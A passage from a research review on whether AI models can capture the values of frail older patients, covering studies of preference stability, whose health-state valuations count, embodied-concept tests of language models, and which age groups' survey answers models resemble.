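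*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020) is a smaller study of people much closer to our patient's situation. The participants were frail people in south London, with a median age of 84, who had recently been acutely ill. They rated the importance of six aims from 0 to 4 at the start and after 12 and 24 weeks. The table shows the percentage who rated each aim at least 3, and the percentage whose ratings for it never varied by more than a point.

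| Aim | Start | 12 weeks | 24 weeks | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending life | 43% | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Better quality of life | 81% | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| Remaining independent | 86% | 82% | 79% | 86% |
| Being comfortable | 89% | 89% | 82% | 86% |
| Supporting people close to them | 77% | 75% | 68% | 82% |
| Staying out of hospital | 82% | 82% | 78% | 81% |

Extending life was the least important and least stable aim, and it rose in importance for about as many participants as it fell. Independence stayed important to most participants, even though they were frail and had recently been ill. When Etkind and colleagues asked for the single most important aim, however, 82% of participants changed their answer at least once. Someone who cares about five things almost equally can easily name a different one each time. In this report's terms, the participants' values mostly held steady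 while their preferences changed.

Of the 82 people who answered at the start, 12 died during the study, so the later figures come from the survivors. Another eight had agreed to take part but needed someone to respond for them, so they could not answer the questions about preferences.

Imagined choices may also be a poor guide to the treatment people later receive. In *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025) linked the answers of 5,373 older Americans to their medical records. The participants imagined being close to death, either in constant severe pain or unable to speak, walk or recognise anyone, and 69% said they would refuse life-prolonging treatment in both cases. Their answers did not predict whether they later received such treatment. They may have changed their minds, or doctors may never have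 learned what they wanted. Either way, a model can't treat the care people received as a record of what they preferred.

### Whose valuation should count

Health services have to choose whose valuations of health states to use, because a valuation can determine whether a treatment gets funded. According to Helgesson and colleagues, the agency that advises the health service in England and Wales recommends valuations from members of the public, who are given descriptions of the states, while its Swedish counterpart prefers valuations from people living in those states.

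Using patients' higher valuations instead of the public's strengthens the case for keeping disabled people alive but weakens the case for curing them. If the public values a year in a wheelchair at 0.7 of a year in full health, restoring a wheelchair user to full health for ten years gains 3 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and keeping a wheelchair user alive for ten years gains 7. If patients value it at 0.9, the cure gains only 1 QALY and the extra years gain 9.

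Supporters of the public's valuations argue that taxpayers fund the service and that patients have an interest in the result. As *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* notes, the Swedish authorities reply that people in a condition know it best. Both sides also appeal to adaptation. Applied to illness, Sen's worry about people who adapt to constrained circumstances becomes an objection to patients' valuations:

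1. People who fall ill often lower their expectations.
2. They may then be satisfied with a life that is much worse than the one they had.
3. So their valuations understate what illness has cost them, and a health service that relies on them will do too little.

In reply, Jølstad cites the philosopher Polly Mitchell, who argues that most adaptation to illness is not of this kind, and that ignoring what patients report risks a "denial of testimony". The cyclist who took up wheelchair aerobics, for example, has not fooled himself. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo holds that something people adapt to may start out bad for them and become good as they develop. Jølstad's own, more limited argument is that adaptation reduces suffering even when it involves denial or low expectations, and that any sensible view of how well someone is doing has to count that. Ignoring adaptation would also make depression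 look less serious than it is, relative to conditions that people get used to.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. A man who has stopped hoping for a ramp may suffer less than one who is still angry, but the council should build the ramp for both. That objection is about what people are owed, though, and our patient isn't deciding how to spend public money, so the arguments about taxpayers don't apply to her. She wants to know what her life would be like. People who need help to wash are the best source on that, provided someone checks how many of them have lowered their expectations and how many were too ill to answer.

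### The earlier self and the later self

Similarly, what our patient wants today may conflict with what she would say a year after accepting the treatment.

Training on human ratings mostly captures what people prefer before they have lived with the outcome. A rater judges an answer about treatment within minutes of reading it, and developers rarely, if ever, ask someone who followed the advice about it a year later. Piet's history shows the problem with relying on such ratings. A system trained on his preferences at diagnosis would have learned that he did not want to live in a wheelchair.

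Following the later self has a different problem, because an AI system can influence what that self wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise alignment research for treating preferences as fixed targets. They argue that preferences change with age and circumstances and that AI systems help shape them, so developers should also govern that influence. For example, people should be able to endorse the changes on reflection, and the system should not manipulate them. A system trained to maximise later approval could fail these requirements badly. People adapt to many outcomes, so our patient might come to approve of poor advice, or the system might gain approval by persuading the patient to want less.

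Whether to follow a person's earlier or later preferences should depend on why they changed. If she has learned that being washed by a stranger stops being humiliating after two weeks, she knows something her earlier self would want to know. If she is content because she no longer expects visitors, her contentment is a poor reason to choose that life for her. If dementia has left her unable to understand the question, what she wrote earlier should count for more, although many people would hesitate to enforce it against someone who seems happy. Her satisfaction score could be the same in all three cases, which is the difficulty Paul raised with the example of lobotomy.

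While the patient can decide for herself, a chatbot doesn't have to choose between the preferences she has now and those she might have after treatment. It can tell her what people who accepted the treatment say about their lives, including those who regret it, and let her decide how much weight to give them. If she can no longer decide, a relative has to choose which preferences to follow, and may well guess wrong. Any model that advises the relative has to make the same choice.

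Even the reports people give later in life are one-sided. People who accepted the treatment and lived can describe how it turned out, but those who declined it and died sooner leave far fewer accounts, and nobody can ask them whether they would decline again.

### Two kinds of testimony in the same text

Models learn from healthy people's forecasts of what illness would be like and from ill people's reports of it, and the two often disagree. The forecasts appear in novels, opinion columns and discussions of living wills, where healthy people describe what they could never bear, while the reports appear in memoirs and on patient forums. Published tables of health values give the forecasts more weight, because agencies in Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK prefer the public's valuations, according to Brazier and colleagues. A model that looks up the value of living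 with severe self-care problems will probably find a number that seems to describe the condition but is based on what mostly healthy people imagined.

How well a model learns patients' valuations depends on how it combines its sources. Suppose 95 texts by healthy people imply that a state is worth 0.5, and five texts by people living in it imply 0.7. A model that gave every text equal weight would arrive at 0.51, so the patients' valuation would have almost no effect. A model that distinguished writers who had lived in the state could give those five texts more weight, if it could identify them. That can be difficult because text often comes without the writer's age or medical history. For example, a woman of 40 in perfect health might write that she would rather die than have a stranger wash her, and so might a woman of 82 who has had a carer for a year.

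## Tests of what models know about the body and feeling

Even if a model could tell which writers had needed a carer, it could still learn only from their words. Researchers can test how much this matters by checking whether models do worst on the parts of meaning that depend most on having a body. According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand a word partly by reactivating what they have seen, felt and done, so understanding "stairs" draws on memories of climbing them. If these theories are right, a model trained on text should be fairly good at judging whether a word is pleasant, and poor at judging how much a thing involves smell or the legs. If the octopus argument is right, the model should fail at both kinds of judgment, because no meaning can be learned from text alone.

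### What blind people know about seeing

People who have been blind since birth or early childhood are the closest human parallel to models trained on text, because they learn about colour and light largely from what others say. A review by Bedny and Saxe, *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, concludes that blindness changes how people represent sensations but leaves their concepts largely unchanged. Philosophers such as John Locke and David Hume had expected blind people to have very different concepts from sighted people.

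In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people who had gone blind early in life and 17 sighted people to rate 100 things, such as a goat, a cello and a lemon. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience each thing through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body. The average rating for vision was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group. This difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. For touch, the averages were 3.35 in the blind group and 2.74 in the sighted group. Because the question was about people in general, the blind participants' own reliance on touch seems to have influenced how they think others experience things.

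Blind people's knowledge is weaker on details. Speed and colleagues describe an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared the two groups' judgments of how similar words were. These judgments shared 87% of their variation for verbs about the mouth but only 37% for birds, which few people touch.

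Blind people also differ from sighted people in how they use what they know. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (Mamus, Speed and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which blind people knew that apples are red but did not use colour when judging which fruits and vegetables were alike. In another study, blind people defining a pencil were less likely than sighted people to mention things like its cylindrical shape and more likely to mention things like paper. Mamus and colleagues asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to list the features of everyday objects and animals, and found that the two groups shared broadly the same knowledge but differed in the details, especially for animals. So blind people often match sighted people when asked directly about a visual property, but differ more when they choose what to mention.

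Blind people are an imperfect parallel for language models because they can still touch and hear, as *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out. They also get hungry and out of breath. Their success shows that language can largely make up for one missing sense in somebody who has the others, but not that it can replace all of them. Models do have far more language to learn from, which may help. According to *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026), blind people vary more than sighted people in how they sort colours, and the variation seems to follow how much experience they have had with colour words.

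### From pleasantness to muscles

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four models a similar rating task with about 4,442 words. The human ratings, from two large existing collections, covered six senses, five kinds of movement (such as actions with the legs or torso), and seven features not directly linked to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. When the instructions asked how much "you" experience something, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings".

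People disagree about such ratings, so a fair test compares a model's agreement with a person to one person's agreement with another. The table counts the comparisons in which the model was not clearly worse.

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

This is the selective failure that grounded theories predict. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why models did worst on movement: people seldom describe movements in writing, and knowing about movement depends more on having a body. More text wouldn't solve the second problem, but it might help with the first. Physiotherapists, for instance, write in detail about how people get out of chairs. The difference matters to our patient because the independence she fears losing consists largely of movements like standing up,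 washing and dressing.

However, Xu and colleagues tested old models. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mid-2023, along with Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0. GPT-4, the newer OpenAI model, had already closed much of the gap with people. For sensations inside the body, such as breathlessness and pain, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 1.84 standard deviations lower than people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was only 0.11 lower. Neither model has a body, so a model can't need one to do well on this particular test.

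GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues examined whether this explained its improvement over GPT-3.5. It had improved most on features related to vision, and how closely a feature was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Google's pair of models, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, including its size, and later comparisons have found less evidence that images help. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, had models rate 3,611 words and found that GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, was no better grounded than GPT-4. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, models that learned from images were no better than their text-only counterparts at telling sensory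 contrasts apart.

Models may also learn only a limited amount from images. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) used sentences that imply how an object looks without stating it. For example, a sentence about an eagle in the sky implies that its wings are spread, while one about an eagle in a nest implies that they are folded. The main model they tested, which learned from images, sound and text, linked such sentences to pictures with the right shape or colour, but not to those with the right orientation or apparent size. Apparent size depends on where the viewer is standing, which photo captions rarely mention. The result may not hold for today's chatbots, which are much larger than the models tested.

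### What comes to mind when nobody asks about feelings

A rating task tells the model which aspect of a word to consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, also tested what models mention when nobody tells them. They repeated an experiment in which people had read abstract words, such as "justice", and listed four things that came to mind for each. The instructions gave the example of "sympathy", for which someone might list "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Each of these belongs to a different category:

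- Sensorimotor: something people can perceive or do ("hug").
- Social: other people and dealings with them ("friends").
- Inner state: feelings, motives and thoughts ("joy").
- Verbal association: related ideas and abstract descriptions ("sun").

Twenty-one models did this ten times for each of 293 words. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also sorted all the models' answers into the categories. Inner states made up 32.5% of people's answers, and verbal associations made up 26.0%. The balance was very different for the leading models that Chlapanis and colleagues examined most closely.

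| | Inner states | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The last column measures whether models and people use each category for the same words. For one category, such as inner states, let *H* be the share of people's answers to a word that fall in it, and *M* the share of the model's answers. The correlation *r* between *H* and *M* across all 293 words is high if the model mentions inner states most for the words where people do, even if it mentions them less often overall. Averaging over the categories gives, for GPT-5.4,

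mean *r* = (0.332 + 0.258 + 0.400 + 0.213) / 4 ≈ 0.30

where the terms are for sensorimotor, inner-state, social and verbal answers. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two separate groups of people would reach 0.97. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375. A second experiment asked for five clues that would help a partner guess a word. There the best model reached 0.37 on abstract words, against 0.92 for people.

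Larger models did no better. Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 0.373 and beat all the leading models in the table. The leading models are far better at almost everything else that involves abstract words, so it is hard to read the score as a measure of how well a model understands them. The score may partly measure a style of answering, and the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to contribute to that style. With the same prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 0.453 without this training and 0.359 with it, and the version without it gave more inner states (22.5% against 17.6%). Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern. The comparison is rough because the versions without chatbot training need several worked examples to do the task at all, and the choice of examples affects their answers.

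Chlapanis and colleagues tested several other explanations. Models might run out of room before they get to feelings, but asking for 12 answers instead of four hardly raised the share of inner states. Models might also be putting too much weight on correctness. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but did not improve GPT-5.4's. Asking models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" the word made the match with people's answers worse for all three leading models. Models have no such moments to recall, and pretending to have them seems to move their answers further from what people say. Similarly, asking a model to play an older person tends to work less well than asking it directly how older people answer.

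The study probably overstates the gap a little. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations. Sorting the answers also takes judgment, and two of the researchers agreed on only 69% of them. When they replaced the sorting model's labels with their own, the correlations changed by just 0.014 on average, but the estimate for people assumes that the same coders sorted both groups' answers. Sharing one sorting model may also have made the models look more alike than they are. None of this could plausibly explain a drop from 0.97 to 0.38. Chlapanis and colleagues' claim that the gap is specific to abstract words is less convincing, because models also reached only 0.36 to 0.53 on concrete words, compared with 0.92 for people.

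### Knowledge that goes unused

The models did better when they had to rate words instead. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the same 21 models 751 nouns and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements about each noun, such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Across 14 such dimensions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated 0.87 for people. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, and the categories that both tasks cover, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing.

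Mentioning emotion in the question would not be enough for a model to rate words correctly if it had never learned which words involve emotion. So the model must contain this information, and the listing task fails to bring it out. The internal activity of models provides some evidence for this too. Chlapanis and colleagues studied two small Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features. Some features closely tracked people's ratings, and turning up one linked to inner states increased the share of inner states in one model's lists by about nine percentage points.

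But rating is a coarser task than listing. A model could rate "grief" as highly emotional on a scale of 1 to 7 without having learned what people feel when they grieve. The models' ratings were also weak on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 for the senses but only 0.12 for movement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.58 on movement, which was still its weakest area. Only one of the 14 dimensions concerned movement, so an oddly worded question might explain the low correlations, but Xu and colleagues had found the same weakness in models three years older.

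Blind people show a similar split between what they know and what they use. They can say that apples are red when asked, but colour doesn't come to mind when they are sorting fruit. Experience may therefore provide, among other things, a sense of what is worth mentioning. If so, a chatbot might answer well if our patient asked how people feel about being washed by a stranger, but might not raise the subject if she asked only about the treatment. A 45-year-old cardiologist could easily make the same omission. Lists of single words are limited evidence about medical advice, but the remedy would be easy, since a developer could instruct the model to consider how each option would feel to live with.

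This finding bears on the third premise of the case against learning values from text, that a model cannot recover what text does not carry. Much of what seems to be missing in the listing task appears when researchers ask the model for it directly, so they should do that before concluding that the model lacks something.

### How much word statistics contain

Modern chatbots don't show clearly what text alone contains, because developers also train them on human ratings and often on images. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. They collected ratings of 3,000 Mandarin words on the senses and movements that Xu and colleagues had used. They represented 2,859 of the words as lists of numbers that summarise which other words tend to appear nearby. They fitted a straight-line formula from these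 numbers to the ratings for nine tenths of those words, then used it to predict the ratings for the rest.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, with 0.78 for vision and 0.39 for taste. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 out of 5 for taste, and the formula predicted 3.0. They rated "longing" 4.2 for sensations inside the body, and the formula predicted 3.6. The low correlation for taste may be due more to the test than to a lack of information in the text, because over 80% of the words scored below 1, which left little variation to predict. The formula is so simple that its results show only the minimum that text contains, and a large language model can presumably extract more.

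The formula did need some human ratings to learn from, and a small number of them can greatly improve a language model too. Wu, Conde and colleagues (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. They then tested whether other words that people rated alike also received similar ratings from the model. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's match on movement improved as well, from 0.11 to 0.35.

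The model improved on words whose ratings it had never seen, so it must have been using what it had learned about those words from text. Training on the ratings seems to have taught it to turn that knowledge into the judgments people make. But the improvement was narrow. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on similar material in the form of questions and answers, its ratings hardly improved. So a model that has learned to rate "stairs" correctly may still not mention breathlessness when someone asks about moving to a two-story house.

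The same approach might work for health. Developers could train a model on the values patients give to some health states, then test whether it predicts patients' values for other states better than before. If it does, a modest number of answers from people who need help washing might correct for a much larger amount of writing by people who don't. Wu and colleagues tested only words, so this is a guess.

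### Young raters and old bodies

All these experiments test concepts. A model could match people's associations with "independence" perfectly and still be unable to predict how many months of life our patient would give up to keep hers. Good results are therefore only initial evidence that a model grasps the values that depend on these concepts, though poor results would be a reason to doubt that it does.

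None of these studies varied the age or health of the people it compared models with. In Xu and colleagues' study, the people who gave the non-sensory ratings averaged 21.7 years old, and those who rated the senses and movements averaged 34.9. The Chinese raters averaged 31. A model that reproduced their answers would have learned how strongly "stairs" involves the legs and lungs for people who mostly climb them without thinking. Our patient might rate the word differently. In Speed and colleagues' study, blind people gave higher ratings for touch even when asked about people in general, so a person's body can affect how they answer questions about everyone.

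Researchers could find out by giving the same word-rating and listing tasks to frail people in their eighties and healthy 30-year-olds. If the two groups answered nearly alike, missing the experience of old age would matter little for concepts, and any loss would have to be in what people want. If they differed, the models that now come closest to the human ratings might be the furthest from our patient's.

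## Which age group models' own answers resemble

Large surveys of opinions and values allow comparisons between age groups, unlike the studies of word ratings. Researchers can ask a model the survey questions without mentioning an age or any other identity, then see which age group's answers are closest to the model's.

### Giving a model an opinion poll

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced the method that most later work follows. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to family life, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so they read off the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) and treated these as the model's spread of opinion. They then compared this with the spread of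 answers in 60 groups of Americans, including four age groups. For a question with *N* answers in order, the score is

alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

where *W* is how many steps along the scale the answers must move, on average, to turn one spread into the other. Suppose the options are "a lot", "some" and "none", the model splits evenly between "a lot" and "some", and every older person chooses "some". Half the model's answers have to move by one step, so *W* is 0.5 and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect match scores 1.

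Santurkar and colleagues listed people over 65 among the groups that all the models represented poorly. The table gives average scores for four of the models. The first two learned only from text, and OpenAI trained the other two further on people's demonstrations or ratings.

| Age | j1-jumbo | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
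| 30–49 | 0.814 | 0.791 | 0.715 | 0.702 |
| 50–64 | 0.809 | 0.785 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
| 65 and over | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.698 |

The text-only models' answers do resemble the oldest group's least, but only by a small margin. A gap of 0.025, like davinci's, amounts to 2.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. For text-davinci-003, the most recent of the four models, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups has almost disappeared. The models' poor match with everyone is more striking. Each of the 60 groups, including people over 65, resembled the American public as a whole more closely than any of the models did.

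### Six age groups in 62 countries

The most detailed study of age is by Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*. They used the World Values Survey, which questioned about 94,000 people between 2017 and 2022, and kept 249 questions in 13 categories such as religion, migration and trust. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and four open models: Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2. For each model they went through the following steps:

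1. They asked every question in eight slightly different formats and averaged the numerical answers.
2. They averaged people's answers for six age groups in each of 62 countries, which gave 372 groups.
3. For each category of questions, they boiled down the answers of the model and the 372 groups to three numbers each. They used principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of questions that capture most of the differences.
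4. They treated the three numbers as a position in space and measured the straight-line distance from the model to each age group in a country.
5. They ranked the six distances, with 1 for the closest group, and fitted a straight line to the ranks from youngest to oldest.

The slope of that line is the study's main result. Suppose a model's ranks, from the group aged 18 to 24 up to the group aged 65 and over, are 2, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 5. Number the age groups *i* = 1 to 6 and call their ranks *r*. Both sets of numbers average 3.5, so

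slope = Σ(*i* − 3.5)(*r* − 3.5) / Σ(*i* − 3.5)² = 15.5 / 17.5 ≈ 0.89

A slope of 1 means each older group is further from the model's answers than the one before, and a slope of −1 means the reverse. This invented model's answers therefore lean strongly towards those of younger people.

Liu and colleagues found that the models' answers were generally closer to those of younger people in the United States, and the pattern in China was similar. The slopes for individual categories were less consistent. Of the 78 slopes (13 categories for each of six models), 46 differed from zero by the study's rather lenient test (*p* < 0.1), and that count includes any that leaned towards the old. All six models had a clear slope on ethical values, such as whether abortion is justifiable, and on how secure people feel. Their answers on happiness and well-being did not lean towards the young.

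Only one model had a clear slope on science and technology, although Liu and colleagues worry that models with the outlook of tech-savvy users could alienate older people. Only one had a clear slope on postmaterialism, an index that comes from Inglehart's work on how generations differ in the weight they give to security and self-expression. This is surprising, because if the models had simply absorbed a young generation's outlook, it would probably show up on that index.

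The lean was also less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps young and old people there differ less on the questions where the models give unusual answers.

They also tried to fix this by asking ChatGPT to suppose that it was from the United States and in a given age range. In eight of the 13 categories, its answers came no closer to that age group's. It did better on some individual questions, such as how often people get news from the radio, where it gave a higher frequency for older people. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), one of several later studies to test giving a model an age, points out that Santurkar and colleagues had tested similar instructions for other groups but not for age.

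### What a ranking leaves out

Ranks don't measure how far apart the groups are. The slope would be 1 whether a model's distances from the six age groups were 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03, 5.04 and 5.05 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, but the model would resemble young people much more than old ones only in the second case. Liu and colleagues correctly reply that the age groups' answers differ significantly from one another, but a survey this large can detect very small differences, and the test compares the age groups with each other, not with the model.

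A model's answers can also be closest to those of young people without being similar to them. For example, on a scale from 1 to 10 for whether something is justifiable, people aged 18 to 24 might average 6, people over 65 might average 4, and the model might answer 10. The model would "lean young" because it is 4 points from the young and 6 from the old, even though the two age groups are only 2 points apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models' answers can be far from those of every age group, and show this for ChatGPT on one question.

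This also makes the significance tests weaker evidence than they seem. If opinions shift steadily with age, almost any model whose answers fall beyond one end of the human range will be closest to the age group at that end and progressively further from the others. The ranks will then be in perfect order, which gives a slope of 1 and a tiny *p*-value however little the age groups differ. Neighbouring age groups also tend to think alike, so the six groups are not independent pieces of evidence.

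The answer varied across the eight formats on 56% of the questions. Liu and colleagues considered the average acceptable because, on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it. But this measure can count "agree" and "disagree" as consistent, because they are next to each other on a four-point scale.

### What the newer audits cover

The models in both studies are obsolete. Liu and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT from June 2023, and the open models were small even then. No study appears to have compared the default answers of models from 2025 or 2026 with those of different age groups, so nobody knows whether current chatbots' answers are closer to young people's than to older people's.

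Several recent studies come close to testing which age group models' own answers resemble. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gave newer models World Values Survey questions without assigning them an identity, but it compared the answers by gender rather than age, and found them very slightly closer to women's. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) includes age groups, but it tests models that developers had tuned to represent particular groups. Most of the other studies compare countries.

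The largest of these is *Do LLMs Have Values?* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), which scored the answers of 106 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and about 95,000 survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart on the paper's measure, and most of the models were further than that from even the country they resembled most. About 92% of the gap came from a difference in average position, rather than from models being more or less varied than people. If these models are that far from every country, it matters much less which age group they are nearest to.

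The results give a weak hint about which age group the models resemble. GPT-5's top two values were stimulation and hedonism, the two that fall most with age in the European data. Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to place because two of its top three values, achievement and stimulation, fall with age, while the third, conformity, rises. This evidence is limited because the World Values Survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, and converting its answers into them gives some odd results. For example, the conversion ranks power as the second most important value for people worldwide, whereas Schwartz's own questionnaires usually rank it at or near the bottom.

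Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, also found sizeable gaps between newer models' answers and people's. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance), the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models were between 0.31 and 0.37 from the answers of people in the countries studied. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because they compared a single answer from each model with the answers of a whole population. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, for example, any single answer is 0.5 away.

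*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored the advice that three leading models gave on personal dilemmas in ten countries. The advice was more individualist than survey answers would suggest, and the gap was largest in Nigeria, where Liu and colleagues had found little lean towards the young. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that a model can show little lean towards any of a country's age groups because its answers are far from those of every group.

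### Why older models' answers leaned young

The simplest explanation for why models' answers lean young is that young people wrote more of the training text. This has some support, because Santurkar and colleagues found that models that had learned only from text resembled people over 65 least. But developers do not publish the ages of the people whose writing they use, and mostly could not find them out. The text also covers many decades. Our 82-year-old patient's generation was 40 in the 1980s, so anything its members wrote then was written in middle age. Text by people in their eighties is therefore probably scarce, but nobody has measured how scarce or linked the shortage to the lean in the answers.

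The ages of paid raters are better documented. According to Santurkar and colleagues, OpenAI's 2022 paper shows that almost none of the workers who helped train its models to follow instructions were 65 or over. More recent projects also have few older raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) set out to include a range of values, but only 46 of its 1,095 raters (4.2%) were over 60, and nearly three quarters were 40 or younger.

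If young raters caused the lean, training on their judgments should widen the gap between the age groups. In OpenAI's models it seems to have narrowed the gap. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the score for people aged 18 to 29 fell by 0.095 and the score for people over 65 fell by 0.072, so the later model was further from everyone and had moved furthest from the young. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than the training on raters' judgments. In AI21's model, the gap widened after similar training, but only slightly, from 0.024 to 0.029. The raters' ages may still matter for advice, where a rater judges a whole answer, but the polls give little reason to think they caused the lean.

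Liu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences pushes models to extremes, such as very firm atheism. Santurkar and colleagues had already found similar extremes in text-davinci-003, which put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions, whereas people nearly always disagree to some extent. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerates the typical liberal view. Zhang and colleagues report that extra training on instructions shifts a model's values and makes its answers more uniform, though the direction of the shift varies between model families.

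A model's lean towards the young could be a side effect of training that pushes its answers towards extremes. If further training moves a model towards the most permissive answer on abortion or divorce, and younger people are more permissive, the model will end up nearer to them, even if all the raters were old. This would also help explain why the lean varies by topic and country, because it should appear only where the young are closer to the extreme that the training favours.

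Models trained only on text do the opposite, according to *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US census bureau's yearly survey to 43 models, which tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel this out, the text-only models split their probability almost evenly between the options on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which nearly everyone says no.

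A model that splits its answers evenly will most resemble the group whose members disagree most with each other. If 55% of young people and 70% of older people answer yes to a question, a model that says yes half the time, as a coin toss would, has an alignment of 0.95 with the young and 0.80 with the old. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues re-examined the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used and found that people over 65 gave the least evenly spread answers of any age group. They argue that this explains at least part of the earlier finding. They saw the same pattern in most models with further training, although those models' answers varied more from question to question.

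This seems the best explanation for the text-only models, because it predicts which groups score badly without assuming anything about who wrote the text. It applies less directly to Liu and colleagues' results, which come from written answers rather than probabilities. But averaging eight inconsistent answers also tends to give a result near the middle of the scale, which may have affected those results too.

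*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* finds that models' answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary little, and that the direction of the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. If so, a model's answers might resemble younger people's on ethics and older people's on happiness for reasons unrelated to age.

A developer could test whether raters' ages determine which age group a model's answers resemble by training two copies of one model, one on ratings from people under 35 and the other on ratings from people over 75, and then giving both the same survey. If both copies' answers moved towards those of young people, the raters' ages could not explain the shift. The developer should shuffle the answer options and report how far each copy's answers are from each age group's, as well as how the groups rank.

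These explanations could all be true even if models have enough information about older people. It also isn't obvious that a model should match any age group's opinions by default. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating their scores as a target, because a model that matches a group's opinions also matches its prejudices. Our patient doesn't need a chatbot that shares the average 82-year-old's views on migration. A lean toward one age group's opinions would harm her if it affected the chatbot's advice, and multiple-choice polls are a poor test of whether it does.

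### More patient than people of any age

Choices about money give another way to compare models with people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Researchers usually summarise people's answers with a hyperbolic formula:

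value today = amount / (1 + *k* × days of delay)

A higher *k* means less patience. The human comparison group had a *k* of about 0.013, so being paid $100 in 100 days was worth about $43 today to them. The models had a *k* below 0.005, which makes the same payment worth at least $67. The models discounted the future three to eight times less than people did.

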